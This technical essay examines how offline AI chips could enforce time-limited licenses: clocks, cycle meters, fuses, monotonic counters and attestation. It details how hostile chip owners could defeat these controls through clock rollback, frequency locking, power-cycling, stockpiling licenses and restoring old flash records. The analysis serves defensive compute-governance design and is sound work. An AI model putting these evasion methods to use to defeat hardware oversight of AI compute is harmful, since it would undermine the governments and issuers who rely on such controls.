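# Trusted timekeeping for time-limited AI chip licenses without network access

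## What an offline chip must measure, and who controls its surroundings

Offline licensing is a proposed control on AI chips, the specialized processors that companies use to train and run large AI models. A chip built for it needs a current license, which is a signed message that lets that one chip run for a stated amount of time or use. When the license runs out, the chip stops or slows down until its owner obtains another. The issuer, who signs the licenses, might be a regulator, the manufacturer or several governments acting jointly. The owner, meaning whoever physically holds the chip, may be a smuggler or a party that has stopped honoring an agreement, so designers treat the owner as a possible attacker.

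*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) explains that nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to a chip in an unknown place, behind shielding, with no internet connection. It therefore proposes a dead man's switch, under which the chip runs only if it has recently received permission. Honest owners may also keep their chips offline, since many leading AI developers want to physically isolate their machines from outside networks to protect them from intruders. Licenses then arrive as files, by email to the owner or on a portable drive. Without a server to supply the date, the chip has to determine from its own circuits whether its license has expired, and the owner controls nearly everything those circuits depend on.

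*Secure, Governable Chips* (Aarne, Fist and Withers, 2024), a report for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, proposed "operating licenses" for data center chips. A security module on each chip would tie its operation to a key that the manufacturer or a regulator renews periodically, much as a product key unlocks commercial software. The same year, Kulp and colleagues at the RAND Corporation, a research institute, described the mechanism as offline licensing and divided it into three parts. Petrie (2024) credited both groups in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* and worked out a specific design in firmware, the built-in software that starts and manages a chip. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), which drew on a workshop of security, machine learning and policy researchers,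 kept the three-part division and went through the components offline licensing would need, including clocks. It also noted a commercial precedent, Intel On Demand, which lets customers buy licenses to unlock functions of a processor they already have.

### License, meter and action

A time-limited licensing system consists of a license, a meter and an action on expiry. In Petrie's firmware design, the license is a small file, signed by the issuer, that contains an allowance, the identity number of one chip and the license's own serial number. The chip's identity number prevents an owner from using one license on many chips, the serial number prevents a chip from using the same license twice, and the signature prevents the owner from forging licenses.

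The meter is the circuit or firmware that counts whatever the license limits. Kulp and colleagues, quoted by O'Gara and colleagues, listed wall-clock time, uptime, energy drawn, arithmetic operations, and data moved to memory as candidates for what to count. Graphics processors already track several of these for performance tuning, but the user can reset those counters, which a licensing meter must prevent.

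The action may be to halt the chip completely or to reduce its performance. Secure boot, which prevents a computer from starting unless its firmware has a valid signature, is an existing mechanism of the first kind.

The chip checks the signature and the numbers, adds the allowance to the meter, counts down, and triggers the action at zero. A meter that counts too little defeats the scheme, because the chip then halts late or never, even if the signature is genuine and the halt mechanism works.

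### Four meanings of "time-limited"

Writers on the subject use "time-limited" loosely. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) presents offline licensing as a form of "time-limited access controls", but the limit it describes is a budget of floating-point operations (FLOP), the elementary arithmetic steps of AI training. A chip could use up that budget in a week or leave it untouched for a decade. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes a secure processor to enforce rules on an AI chip. Its license is limited in time so that the authority can revoke it by declining to issue the next one, which works only if the old license actually expires.

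A license can limit a chip's use in at least four ways. A calendar expiry is a date after which the chip must stop, regardless of earlier use. Elapsed time since activation counts from when the owner loads the license, including periods when the chip has no power. Powered-on time counts only the hours when the chip has power. A usage budget is an amount of work, measured in operations or clock cycles, with no expiry date.

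Suppose the issuer signs a 30-day license on day 0. The owner loads it on day 20, runs the chip at half load for five days, unplugs it for 60 days and plugs it in again on day 85.

| What "30 days" means | When the license ends | State on day 85 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Calendar expiry | Day 30 | Expired 55 days ago |
| Elapsed time since activation | Day 50 | Expired 35 days ago |
| Powered-on time | Day 110, if the chip now runs without a break | 25 days left |
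| Usage budget worth 30 days at full load | Day 140, if the chip stays at half load | 27.5 days of full-load work left |

The last two rows are harmless if the issuer wants to cap the amount of computing between renewals, because the owner still gets only the permitted amount, but later. They are a serious gap if the issuer wants to stop all chips by a certain date, for instance after somebody discovers that a class of models is dangerous. Petrie lists the resulting attack as license stockpiling, in which owners save up licenses while the issuer still grants them freely and use them after approvals have stopped. O'Gara and colleagues suggest clocks that hold the real date, so that a stockpiled license with a date on it expires. *Resourced Authority* (2026), a more recent model of AI governance, puts a budget and an expiry into one signed authorization, and the device halts when it reaches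 either.

The limits also place different requirements on the hardware. A usage budget requires a reliable count but does not require measuring time. Powered-on time requires a clock that runs while the chip is on and memory to store the running total. For elapsed time, the clock must also run while the chip is off. For a calendar expiry, the chip must at some point have received the date from a trusted source.

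### Clocks, signatures and fuses

An electronic clock counts pulses from an oscillator, a circuit that produces electrical pulses at a nearly constant frequency, usually using a quartz crystal. Dividing the count by the oscillator's nominal frequency gives the elapsed seconds. The actual frequency always differs slightly from the nominal one, and it shifts with temperature, age and supply voltage. Engineers call this error in rate drift and state it in parts per million (ppm). A drift of 1 ppm adds up to 0.0864 seconds a day, so a quartz clock with a typical drift of 20 ppm is wrong by about 52 seconds after 30 days.

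A plain counter starts from zero whenever the power comes on. A real-time clock holds the actual date and time, and in most computers a small battery keeps it running while the machine is off. A secure real-time clock also resists any attempt by the owner to reset or slow it. A monotonic counter is simpler. It stores a number that can rise but never fall, even after the power is lost. By itself, it records how many times something has happened but not when.

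Signatures let the chip verify that a message came from the issuer. The issuer signs with a private key, and the chip holds the matching public key, which can check signatures but not make them. Petrie notes that an owner who scans a chip with his off-switch design finds no secret to steal. A signature proves who wrote a message but not that the message is new, so the chip also uses a nonce, a number used only once. It generates, say, 128 random bits, sends them out with its request, and accepts only a signed answer that contains the same bits. A recorded answer to an earlier request fails because it contains a different nonce.

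One-time fuses are tiny links in the silicon that a chip can burn through but never restore. Antifuses instead change permanently from insulating to conducting. A row of fuses can hold a record that survives power loss and no software can reverse.

### What the owner controls

Most chip security protects a device's user against outsiders. With licensing, as O'Gara and colleagues point out, the user may be the attacker and has physical access to the chip. The owner controls when the chip has power, as well as its voltage and temperature. The owner also runs the host computer, the server the chip plugs into, and supplies any clock signal that reaches the chip from the circuit board. Every message to or from the chip passes through equipment the owner controls. Petrie's off-switch design treats everything outside a small security circuit as untrusted, even the rest of the chip.

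The owner can exercise much of this power through software alone. *TriHaRd* (2025), a paper on trusted time for protected programs, describes the time stamp counter of recent Intel processors, a register that rises at a fixed rate and can serve as a clock. The operating system can overwrite its value. A hypervisor, the software that runs several virtual machines on one computer, can add an offset to the readings and multiply them by a factor. A hostile owner could use a negative offset to set the clock back so that an expired license looks valid (clock rollback), or a factor below one to make the clock count less time than has passed (frequency manipulation). A licensing clock that relied on this register could not be trusted on a machine whose owner wanted to cheat.

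The owner can also interfere with messages by withholding them, delaying them, or resending old ones, but cannot forge the issuer's signature. Nonces let the chip reject old messages. Delay is harder to deal with, because a time stamp that arrives three weeks late still has a valid signature. *SoK* (2025), a survey of how trustworthy digital clocks are, covers systems that keep a program's network traffic from being read or altered, and finds that they still don't stop untrusted system software from holding packets back.

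The issuer controls the signing key and the chip's design, which can't be changed after the chip leaves the factory. The issuer can write new firmware, but an offline chip receives it only if the owner installs it. The scheme depends on the key staying secret, since an owner who stole it could sign any number of licenses.

Owners differ in how hard they will try to defeat a chip's controls. O'Gara and colleagues use three levels from Aarne, Fist and Withers. In a minimally adversarial context, attackers spend little and are very averse to discovery. In a covertly adversarial one, they spend substantial sums but still want to avoid discovery. In an openly adversarial one, they spend very large sums and do not care about being discovered. Petrie designs his off-switch mainly against a covert project with about a billion dollars, and describes a state openly unlocking the chips it possesses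 as the more ambitious case. Scher and Thiergart (2024) treat well-resourced states as the main threat in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* because their subject is treaties. CNAS cautioned that commercial versions of the necessary security features do not usually defend against a well-funded attacker with physical access to the hardware.

Attacks on a chip's sense of time do not correspond neatly to these levels. Opening a package to reach an oscillator takes equipment and skill, and somebody must repeat the work on every chip. Petrie argues that the most worrying attacks are those that an owner can apply cheaply to thousands of chips. Switching chips off is such an attack. The owner loses only the use of the chips while they are off, and the attack looks the same as maintenance or storage, which owners with no bad intentions also switch chips off for.

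### Why a chip cannot measure time without power

When a chip with no battery loses power, its oscillator stops, so nothing counts the time. Working memory loses its contents, while permanent memory, such as flash or fuses, keeps its contents. The stored contents are therefore the same whether power returns after an hour or a year. If no message comes in, or if the owner supplies the same messages each time, the inputs are the same too. A program's result depends only on stored contents and inputs, so no program can then let the chip run after an hour but stop it after a year. A random number generator doesn't help, because its outputs follow the same distribution in both cases.

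The argument assumes that nothing in the chip changes measurably while the power is off, which is not strictly true. Charge leaks out of capacitors and memory cells, and a circuit could in principle use the remaining charge to make a rough estimate of how much time has passed. But charge leaks faster in heat and slower in cold, and the owner controls the temperature. Leakage is therefore a weak basis for a license, because the owner could cool the chip to make the gap appear shorter.

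The chip can still calculate a lower bound on the current time. If the last trustworthy evidence, such as the signing date on a license, shows that the time was at least *T*, and the chip has counted *P* of powered-on time since that evidence arrived, then the time is now at least *T* + *P*. The true time is *T* + *P* + *G*, where *G* is all the time the chip failed to count, and nothing inside the chip sets an upper limit on *G*. A chip that enforces an expiry date *E* using only this bound stops when *T* + *P* reaches *E*, and by then the true date is *E* + *G*.

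In the earlier example, the signing date is day 0 and the expiry is day 30. The chip would stop on day 110, which is 80 days late, because it counts neither the 60 days without power nor the 20 days before the owner loaded the license.

Switching a chip off gives its owner no extra running time, since the chip still runs for 30 days in all, but it lets the owner choose when to use those days. This is no help to somebody who needs the chips around the clock, but an owner who expects the issuer to stop renewing licenses can store licensed chips and use them after the date the licenses were meant to expire.

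No program can measure how long a chip has been without power, so the designer has to decide how the chip should count that time. Petrie's off-switch treats the license as expired. Its allowance starts at zero at every power-on, so the owner needs a fresh license after every interruption. If the chip instead counts the gap as no time at all, the owner can keep using the same license, but the issuer may find that it lasts longer than intended. The designer can also avoid the gap with a battery inside the protected part of the device, or have the chip get signed statements of the time from outside.

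### Three properties of a trusted clock

Suppose a license allows a chip to run until its clock has advanced by *L*. The owner benefits if more than *L* of real time passes before the clock gets there. A trusted clock has to exclude the only three ways this can happen: the reading jumps back, the clock runs slow, or the clock stops for a while.

It must therefore never go back. An owner who can set the clock back by a month every month has a permanent license.

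The clock's rate must also be bounded. If the clock can run slow by at most a fraction *r*, a license issued for time *L* lasts at most *L* / (1 − *r*). At 20 ppm, a 30-day license could run 52 seconds over, which is too little to matter to an issuer. To gain a full day, the owner would have to slow the clock by about 3.2 percent, or 32,000 ppm. The crystal therefore doesn't need to be very accurate, as long as the owner cannot push it far outside its normal range.

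And the clock must keep running through power loss, because otherwise *G* has no ceiling and the date on the license means very little.

A rate bound that held at all times, including when the chip has no power, would imply the other two properties. Treating the three separately is still useful because different hardware provides them. A monotonic counter cannot go backward but does not measure elapsed seconds, an oscillator has a steady rate only while it has power, and a battery keeps a clock running but does not stop anyone from resetting it.

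Existing work on trusted clocks covers these requirements unevenly. In *Triad*, Fernandez, Brito and Fetzer (2023) built a time service for cloud programs on machines whose operator may be hostile, and they describe its time stamps as monotonically increasing with bounded error. For continuity, the service relies on several clock servers that support one another, but an isolated chip has no other servers to rely on. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (2024), a memo on enforcing rules inside AI hardware, comes closer to covering all the requirements. It calls for a real-time clock with tamper detection and resistance to clock-specific attacks, and for a power source independent of outside supply.

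A slow clock harms the issuer by making the license last longer than intended, while a fast clock deprives the owner of part of an allowance the issuer had approved. Ordinary drift is too small to matter to either, but a defective clock could stop a chip days early, and a large training run depends on thousands of chips at once. O'Gara and colleagues raise the same concern about tamper sensors, whose false alarm rate can be negligible for one chip but become an operating problem across a cluster.

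The owner has a motive to slow the chip's clock but not to speed it up, so the issuer can set the license length by assuming the largest possible slowdown. If the owner can slow the clock by at most 5 percent and the chip must stop within 30 days, the issuer writes the license for 28.5 days on the chip's clock. An owner who doesn't tamper with the clock therefore loses a day and a half of use per license.

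## Counting clock cycles instead of time

A chip works in steps, one for each pulse of its internal clock. These pulses are called clock cycles, and a usage budget can be a set number of them. Petrie based his firmware design on this kind of budget. He wanted the simplest form of offline licensing that a manufacturer could deliver within a year, ideally as an update to chips it had already sold.

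### From power-on to halt

When the owner switches the chip on, secure boot checks that the firmware has the manufacturer's signature. The chip also stores a minimum version number that can only rise, which keeps the owner from going back to older signed firmware that has no licensing in it. The licensing routine then runs as follows:

1. The firmware looks in permanent memory for a license. If it finds no acceptable one, the chip sends an error message asking for more and refuses to compute.
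2. To accept a license, the firmware checks that the device ID matches the chip's own, that the license ID is higher than any the chip has used before, that the allowance is reasonable (a negative number is not), and that the issuer's signature is valid. The issuer's public key is part of the firmware, so the manufacturer's signature protects it from replacement.
3. The firmware records the license ID in secure memory, which marks the license as used.
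4. It adds the allowance to the meter, and the owner can use the chip normally.
5. It subtracts cycles from the meter as they go by. At zero the chip halts and returns to step 1.

Because the chip compares license IDs by size, it needs to remember only the highest one it has used. The owner must therefore use licenses in order, since loading number 7 makes numbers 5 and 6 unusable. The chip records each license before crediting it, so an owner who interrupts the routine halfway loses a license and gains nothing. The chip can hold several licenses in reserve and move from one to the next without stopping work. In this minimal version, the owner loses whatever remains on the meter when the power goes off, because saving it would require memory that the chip can rewrite but the owner cannot.

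The firmware also has to keep checking the cycle counter. Petrie warns that an owner might find a way to run the chip without triggering the checks, and he suggests tying them to operations that happen often and are hard to disable. The exact interval between checks matters little. If a chip running at 1.7 GHz (1.7 billion cycles a second) checked only once a second, it could overrun a budget of 10^15 cycles by at most 0.0002 percent.

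### Why cycles

Petrie gives four reasons for choosing clock cycles. Cycles are the closest proxy for time in use, which is a simple quantity to base regulation on. The design only has to enable or disable a chip, so it doesn't need to tell one kind of work from another. All AI chips can count cycles. They also probably contain several clocks, which the firmware could compare to detect tampering.

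O'Gara and colleagues summarize his argument a little differently, calling cycles an effective proxy for the number of operations used to train a model. A cycle count tracks running time only if the clock frequency stays fixed, and the owner can change the frequency. For the count to track operations, the chip must do a steady amount of arithmetic per cycle. Real workloads vary, but the chip's circuits set a maximum per cycle, so a limit on cycles also limits total arithmetic. The count is therefore a better measure of work than of time, although Petrie lists time in use first.

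### What 10^15 cycles allow

Petrie's example license allows 10^15 clock cycles on one particular chip. A chip running at *f* cycles per second uses up *N* cycles in *N* / *f* seconds, so the license lasts about 6.8 days at 1.7 GHz and 11.6 days at 1.0 GHz.

Changing the frequency takes no special equipment. Wassermann, Dollenbacher and colleagues (2026) note in *Leveraging NVML GPM for NVIDIA GPU Monitoring* that the cycle count of a graphics processor (GPU) depends on its frequency, which an operator can lock with a single command. In their example, they lock it at 1.98 GHz. At that frequency, Petrie's license would last 5.8 days. They consider locking undesirable in normal use because it wastes energy or reduces performance, but an owner trying to make a license last would accept the lower performance.

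But the owner gets no extra cycles this way. If the chip does *w* operations per cycle, the total work under the license is

(*N* / *f*) × *f* × *w* = *N* × *w*,

and the frequency cancels out. At 1.0 GHz the chip runs for 4.8 days longer than at 1.7 GHz and does the same amount of work.

The published peak speed of Nvidia's H100, a data center GPU introduced in 2022, works out to roughly 500,000 16-bit operations per cycle, so one example license covers at most about 5 × 10^20 operations. A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, required developers to report training runs above 10^26 operations. Such a run would use up at least 200,000 of these licenses, for instance ten on each of 20,000 chips.

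An issuer can also add up the budgets it has granted by any date to get an upper limit on the work that all licensed chips have done by then, however often the owner switches them off or slows them down. This limit would suit the treaty verification that Scher and Thiergart describe, in which a data center accounts for its chip-hours and shows that too few remain unexplained for a forbidden training run. At 1.98 GHz, the example license allows 140 chip-hours. A cycle budget does not restrict when the owner uses those hours, so the issuer still cannot tell when they will fall.

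### How work can escape the count

Even the limit on work depends on which clock signal the meter counts. Large chips have several clocks. If the meter counts one that does not drive the arithmetic units, the owner may be able to slow that clock while the arithmetic units run at full speed. With the counted clock at 0.1 GHz and the arithmetic units at 1.7 GHz, the owner gets 17 times the intended work, and the example license lasts 116 days at full speed. The meter should therefore count the clock signal that reaches the arithmetic units.

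Memory usually has its own clock too, which gives the owner a smaller advantage without tampering. When a large language model writes text, the chip often spends more time waiting for data from memory than doing arithmetic. If the owner lowers the processor clock from 1.7 to 1.0 GHz and leaves the memory at full speed, up to 1.7 times as much data arrives per counted cycle. For this kind of work, slowing the chip yields more output per license, though output per cycle never exceeds the chip's peak.

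Another gap comes from clock gating, which saves power by stopping the clock to idle circuits. A meter on a gated clock counts only while its own part of the chip is busy. The H100 has more than a hundred processing blocks, and if the meter sat in one of them, an owner could leave that block idle and run the others without using up the license. A meter on a clock that never stops would prevent this, but it would also use up honest owners' licenses while their chips are idle.

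Owners can also get more useful work out of each cycle. According to *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026), matrix multiplication accounts for over 90 percent of the arithmetic in large language models and runs most efficiently on specialized circuits called tensor cores. A program that makes better use of these cores does more per cycle. Switching from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers on an H100 also doubles the peak number of operations per cycle. An issuer can allow for both by assuming that the chip does as much in every cycle as the hardware permits. This assumption does not account for better training methods, which produce a more capable model from the same number of operations. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) lists such gains among the main threats to any governance scheme based on computing power.

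Finally, the owner can attack the meter physically, for example by tampering with the wires that carry its signals. Petrie concedes that this is hard to prevent in general. Following Kulp and colleagues, he proposes using several meters that check one another, so that an attacker has to falsify all of them consistently. The owner must lose something when a check fails, such as the rest of the current budget. Otherwise the owner could keep trying until an attack succeeded.

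### Other things a meter could count

Most of the alternatives that Kulp and colleagues listed limit something different from cycles, and the owner gets around each in a different way.

| Meter | What a budget limits | How an owner can get more from it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wall-clock time | The date on which use ends | Reset or slow the clock, or cut its power |
| Uptime | Hours with power | Slow the clock that times the hours |
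| Clock cycles | Work, up to the chip's peak per cycle | Do more per cycle, or slow only the counted clock |
| Energy | Electricity drawn | Lead current past the sensor, or run the chip more efficiently |
| Multiply-accumulate operations | Arithmetic | Move work to arithmetic units without a meter |
| Memory traffic | Data moved to and from memory | Do more arithmetic on each piece of data |

Wall-clock time and uptime both depend on a clock that the owner may be able to slow. A license could limit energy instead, since all computing uses electricity, but a chip normally calculates energy by measuring power and multiplying by time, so a slow clock would make the energy reading too low as well. The amount of work per joule also changes with voltage, temperature and the type of work. Ansari notes that power readings alone cannot distinguish AI training from climate simulation or other heavy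 computing, and Scher and Thiergart expect that sorting workloads by power draw would be difficult if a state were trying to hide them. This is a problem for monitoring, but a budget that covers all uses of the chip does not require identifying the workload.

Counting multiply-accumulate operations, the paired multiplications and additions that make up matrix arithmetic, comes closest to measuring what regulators care about. The EU's AI Act sets its threshold for the most capable models in floating-point operations, and *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* proposes license budgets in the same unit. An operation count doesn't depend on frequency or on how busy the chip is, so idle time doesn't use up an honest owner's budget. But every kind of arithmetic unit needs a meter. A table that O'Gara and colleagues adapted from Kulp and colleagues lists floating-point units, used for high-accuracy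 matrix multiplication, separately from integer units, used for high-speed multiplication. If the license covered only floating-point units, an owner could convert a model to integers and run it without limit. The issuer would also have to decide how many 8-bit operations equal one 16-bit operation.

Memory traffic is easier to count because all of it passes through a few interfaces. But capping it limits computing only loosely, since a program can fetch a block of data once and use it many times. Memory traffic may be more useful as a cross-check on another meter. If a chip reported very few cycles but had moved enormous amounts of data, its cycle count would be faulty or falsified.

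Clock cycles seem a reasonable choice for a license that only switches chips on and off. Counting them requires one counter in the right place, and the issuer doesn't have to rank different kinds of arithmetic. If the aim were to cap the size of individual training runs, counting operations would fit better and would justify the extra hardware.

### Why ordinary counters will not do

AI chips already have performance counters for most of these quantities. Ansari, drawing on the RAND work, reports that an H100 tracks floating-point operations, instructions, memory accesses, power and traffic over two kinds of data link, among other things. Engineers who want to know why a program is slow set a counter to zero, run part of the program and read the result. They therefore need counters they can reset, but a licensing meter must not be resettable.

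Monfared and colleagues add that on current GPUs, software with full control of the host computer can also forge or suppress a counter's readings. They note that even the H100 has no built-in way to keep a sealed log of its use. Petrie's design partly addresses this because signed firmware on the chip reads the meter, so the host can't alter the value on the way. That doesn't help if the host can write to the counter itself.

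A "secure meter", as O'Gara and colleagues call it, would count the same things but keep the value outside the user's control. Nobody could reset it except on permitted occasions, such as a license renewal. Other protected parts of the chip would need to be able to read it and confirm that the number came from the right chip and had not been altered. These are requirements, not yet a design, and the same paper lists how to prevent resets and protect readings in transit as research questions.

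Monfared and colleagues tried to detect GPU use without trusted counters. In their method, an outside party sends the GPU computing puzzles and times the answers, because a GPU busy with other work responds more slowly. They present the results as indications of use, not proof. The method cannot meter an offline chip because it needs the outside party and a connection fast enough for useful timing.

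Ansari assesses 20 hardware mechanisms for AI governance on a four-step scale from "currently deployable" to "speculative". On-chip metering is rated "requires R&D", one step above the bottom, meaning that it is technically plausible but lacks a working prototype. Ansari compares three ways to build a meter: spreading thousands of small security circuits across the chip, putting a single supervising processor in a tamper-proof enclosure, and adapting the existing performance counters. Adapting the counters is the cheapest option but, in Ansari's judgment, the weakest against an adversary, because the counters were designed for debugging and can be accessed through firmware interfaces. Ansari would use them for domestic regulation of cooperative companies and reserve the enclosed processor for international agreements.

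Estimates of how long this would take vary widely. In 2024 Petrie guessed three months for a proof of concept and six for a more robust version, but stressed that the details of the chips were not public. Ansari repeats the CNAS report's estimate of 18 months to four years for development, then another four years before enough chips had the feature. Much of the difference arises because Petrie was describing firmware for existing chips, which he accepted a well-equipped attacker could defeat, while the longer estimate is for new hardware.

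### Saving licenses for later

Even a tamper-proof cycle meter does not prevent stockpiling, because unused cycles never expire. An owner who is refused more cycles can still use all those left from earlier grants.

If the issuer grants each chip one 10^15-cycle license a week and the owner uses only every other one, each chip will have 26 unused licenses after a year, enough to run for 177 days at 1.7 GHz. Each license works on only one chip, so the owner cannot pool them on a few machines. This restriction does little to hinder an owner who plans to run the whole cluster at once.

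Petrie proposes that the issuer require proof that a chip has used its earlier licenses before granting more. The proof is an attestation, a report that the chip signs with its own private key. The manufacturer keeps a list of the matching public keys, so the issuer can check the signature. Because license IDs only rise, the owner can't reuse an old report, which would show a lower ID than the issuer expects. If the issuer never lets a chip have more than two unused licenses, the reserve stays below two weeks of full-speed running.

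The proof depends on the chip's private key remaining secret. An owner who extracted the key could report licenses as used and keep them. The proof also has a small gap, because the firmware marks a license as used when it credits the budget, before the chip has run any of those cycles. The owner could therefore have almost one full budget left on the meter in addition to the reserve, but only while the chip stays on.

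Attestation also does not cancel the last reserve, which can be a lot of computing across a large cluster. Two example licenses on each of 100,000 H100s add up to 10^26 operations at peak speed, or 4 × 10^25 at 40 percent of peak. The owner could switch the cluster off on the day of the refusal and do that work years later, unless the license also had an expiry date that the chip could check. Petrie rates attestation as medium in importance, below verified firmware and secure memory. That rating seems too low for an issuer that wants licensing mainly as an emergency stop.

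Smaller licenses would shrink the reserve but make more work for honest owners. With budgets of 10^14 cycles, two unused licenses would together last only 33 hours at 1.7 GHz. However, every chip would need a new license about every 16 hours, so the owner of an isolated cluster of 100,000 chips would have to carry in about 147,000 licenses a day.

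## Keeping the count through power loss

Petrie's firmware design does not save the meter at power-off. If a chip loses power an hour after its owner loads a 10^15-cycle license, the owner loses almost seven days of approved use at 1.7 GHz. The chip could avoid this by keeping two totals in permanent memory: the cycles it has ever run and the cycles its licenses have ever allowed. It would halt when the first total reached the second. O'Gara and colleagues propose monotonic counters for such totals.

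The owner decides when the power fails, though, and can make it fail thousands of times.

### When to record use

Suppose the chip saves its total once an hour and keeps the latest reading only in working memory between saves. If the owner cuts the power after 59 minutes, the chip restarts from the last saved value, and those 59 minutes are never counted. An owner who does this before every save can run the chip indefinitely on one license. AI training programs already save their own progress at regular intervals, so the owner loses little besides restart time. If a restart took ten minutes, the chip would still do useful work about 86 percent of the time.

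Saving the count at unpredictable times helps surprisingly little. If saves happened at random, once an hour on average, an owner who cut the power every ten minutes would still leave about 92 percent of the use uncounted, though they would have to restart more often.

The better remedy is for the chip to record an hour of use before it allows that hour of work. Cutting the power partway through then gains the owner nothing and wastes the rest of the hour. An honest owner loses half an hour per outage on average. O'Gara and colleagues suggest a variant in which the chip adds a fixed amount to the stored value at each start. If that amount is at least as large as the interval between saves, it covers any use the chip failed to record. In both versions the chip must finish writing the new value before it does any work.

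Petrie's firmware also deducts in advance. It marks a license as used before crediting it, so the interval is the whole license. Shorter intervals waste less of the license per outage but need more writes, and the type of memory limits how many writes a chip can make.

A power cut during a save can also damage the stored count, and O'Gara and colleagues warn designers to expect attackers to time power cuts this way. A common precaution is to keep two copies with checksums and overwrite only the older one, so that one copy is always intact. If the chip finds no intact copy, it should refuse to run, because treating a damaged count as zero would let the owner reset the count by damaging it.

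### Fuses, flash and capacitors

Fuses are the hardest kind of memory to set back, but they cannot store a rising count in ordinary binary. Going from 1 to 2 changes 01 to 10, which would require a burned fuse to return to zero. O'Gara and colleagues therefore suggest unary counting, in which the chip burns one fuse at a time and the count is the number of burned fuses. This suits rare events such as license activations.

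Petrie guessed in his firmware paper that existing AI chips might have tens or hundreds of unused fuse bits. At one bit per 10^15-cycle license, a hundred bits would last less than two years of full-speed running. He suggests larger licenses to make the bits last longer, but in his design a larger license also means a larger loss when the power fails. New chips could have more bits. In his later off-switch paper, Petrie calculated that recording one license a day for five years would take about 2,000 antifuse bits, and recording one an hour would take 43,800.

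Burning an antifuse requires a higher voltage than the surrounding circuits use, and Petrie warns that an attacker may be able to disable the source of that voltage. The chip could not then mark a license as used, so it should read each bit back and credit the license only if the bit has changed.

The chip can store large numbers in flash memory and rewrite them, but every write wears the memory out a little. *Trust Management as a Service* (2020) reports that the counters in Trusted Platform Modules (TPMs), the small security chips in most PCs and servers, manage about ten increments a second and wear out after 300,000 to 1.4 million writes. Flash is therefore far too slow to record every clock cycle, so the chip has to keep the running count in working memory and save it to flash only periodically.

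Hourly saves for five years make 5 × 365 × 24 = 43,800 writes, about 15 percent of the lowest endurance figure of 300,000. Extra power cuts add to the total. An owner who restarted the chip every minute would reach 300,000 writes in about seven months, so the chip must also halt when its memory wears out.

A capacitor can reduce both flash wear and the license time honest owners lose in outages. It stores enough charge to copy the exact count from working memory to flash after the supply fails. The owner has a reason to make this last save fail, for instance by damaging the capacitor or the circuit that detects the falling voltage. O'Gara and colleagues propose combining the capacitor with regular saves, perhaps once an hour. If the chip went back to the latest hourly save whenever the final save was missing, disabling the capacitor would again give the owner uncounted use. A safer rule is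 to add a full hour at the next start unless the chip finds a valid final save. The chip must also cancel that save as it restarts, so that it cannot be reused after a later power cut. Under this rule, honest owners lose no license time in ordinary outages, and disabling the capacitor only shortens the license.

Without a capacitor, the amount of time that the chip counts as used in advance determines both the wear and the possible loss. The figures below assume that the chip runs continuously at 1.7 GHz.

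| Charged in advance | Writes in five years | Most use lost per power cut | Suitable memory |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One minute | 2,628,000 | One minute | More writes than the TPM counters endure |
| Ten minutes | 262,800 | Ten minutes | Flash, close to the lowest endurance figure |
| One hour | 43,800 | One hour | Flash |
| One day | 1,825 | One day | Flash, or about 2,000 fuses |
| One 10^15-cycle license | About 268 | 6.8 days | Flash, or about 270 fuses |

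Hourly charging looks like a reasonable choice for most owners, provided they can't reach the flash. Often they can, because the flash tends to be a separate component on the circuit board. Manufacturers generally can't build flash cells into the most advanced logic chips.

### Restoring an old copy

When the count sits in external flash, the owner can copy the whole record and write it back later, even if encryption prevents the owner from reading it and a signature prevents the owner from changing it. The old copy still has a genuine signature from the AI chip, and nothing in it shows that a newer one has existed. *Authenticated Key-Value Stores with Hardware Enclaves* (2019) calls this a rollback attack, in which the untrusted host replaces stored data with an older but authentic version.

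*ROTE* (Matetic, Ahmed and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the attack with a bank account that holds 300. The attacker empties the account by sending 100 to one person and 200 to another, then restores the state from before the payments and sends another 100 to someone else. The owner of a licensed chip would save the state just after the chip has credited the license's 10^15 cycles. Each time the owner restores that state, the chip gains another 6.8 days at 1.7 GHz, so a single license can last as long as the chip. Petrie raises the same objection to keeping his list of used licenses in ordinary flash, because signing the list would prevent simple edits but would not stop someone from reloading an earlier list.

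To detect an old copy, the chip needs one number that the owner cannot reset to an earlier value. It puts a sequence number in each record and raises an internal monotonic counter to match. At the next start, it accepts only the record whose number agrees with the counter. The record can be large and stored outside the chip, while the counter needs only a little protected memory. However, each save uses one increment, so the limits on fuses and flash apply to the counter. *Authenticated Key-Value Stores with Hardware Enclaves* proposes collecting several updates in a buffer before each increment. This uses fewer increments but lets an attacker undo any updates made since the last one, so a licensing chip would again have to deduct that use from the license in advance.

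A power cut between writing the record and raising the counter leaves the two one step apart. If the chip raised the counter first, an honest owner's record would look out of date and the chip would lock. The chip should instead write the record first, then raise the counter, and start work only after both steps. At restart, it can accept a record that is one step ahead and raise the counter to match.

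Replay-protected external memory has its own counter. It is usually a replay-protected memory block (RPMB), a reserved area in many embedded flash devices, typically 128 kilobytes to several megabytes in size. The AI chip and the memory share a secret key. Every write must include the memory's current counter value and a checksum made with the key, so the memory rejects a replayed write. Every read request includes a nonce, so the AI chip rejects a replayed answer. The 32-bit counter could register about 4.3 billion writes, although the flash may wear out sooner. *CRISP* (2024), a system for protecting the stored data of cloud programs, uses an RPMB device as its model because RPMB lasts much longer and responds faster than the other off-the-shelf counters in its comparison.

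The main weakness of RPMB for licensing is the shared key. An owner who extracted the key from either component could write any count. A chip that only checks signatures holds no such key, so adding RPMB gives an attacker a new secret to extract.

### Intel's SGX counters

Intel once offered a monotonic counter service to deal with rollback. Its Software Guard Extensions (SGX) run a program inside an enclave, an area of memory that even the operating system cannot read. An enclave can store encrypted data on disk, but the processor does not track which version is the latest. On Intel's user forum, Sam5 asked in *SGX enclaves* whether an enclave could defend itself against rollback. An Intel representative replied that the processor does not directly provide this protection and recommended the counters and trusted time of the management engine, a separate controller in Intel systems.

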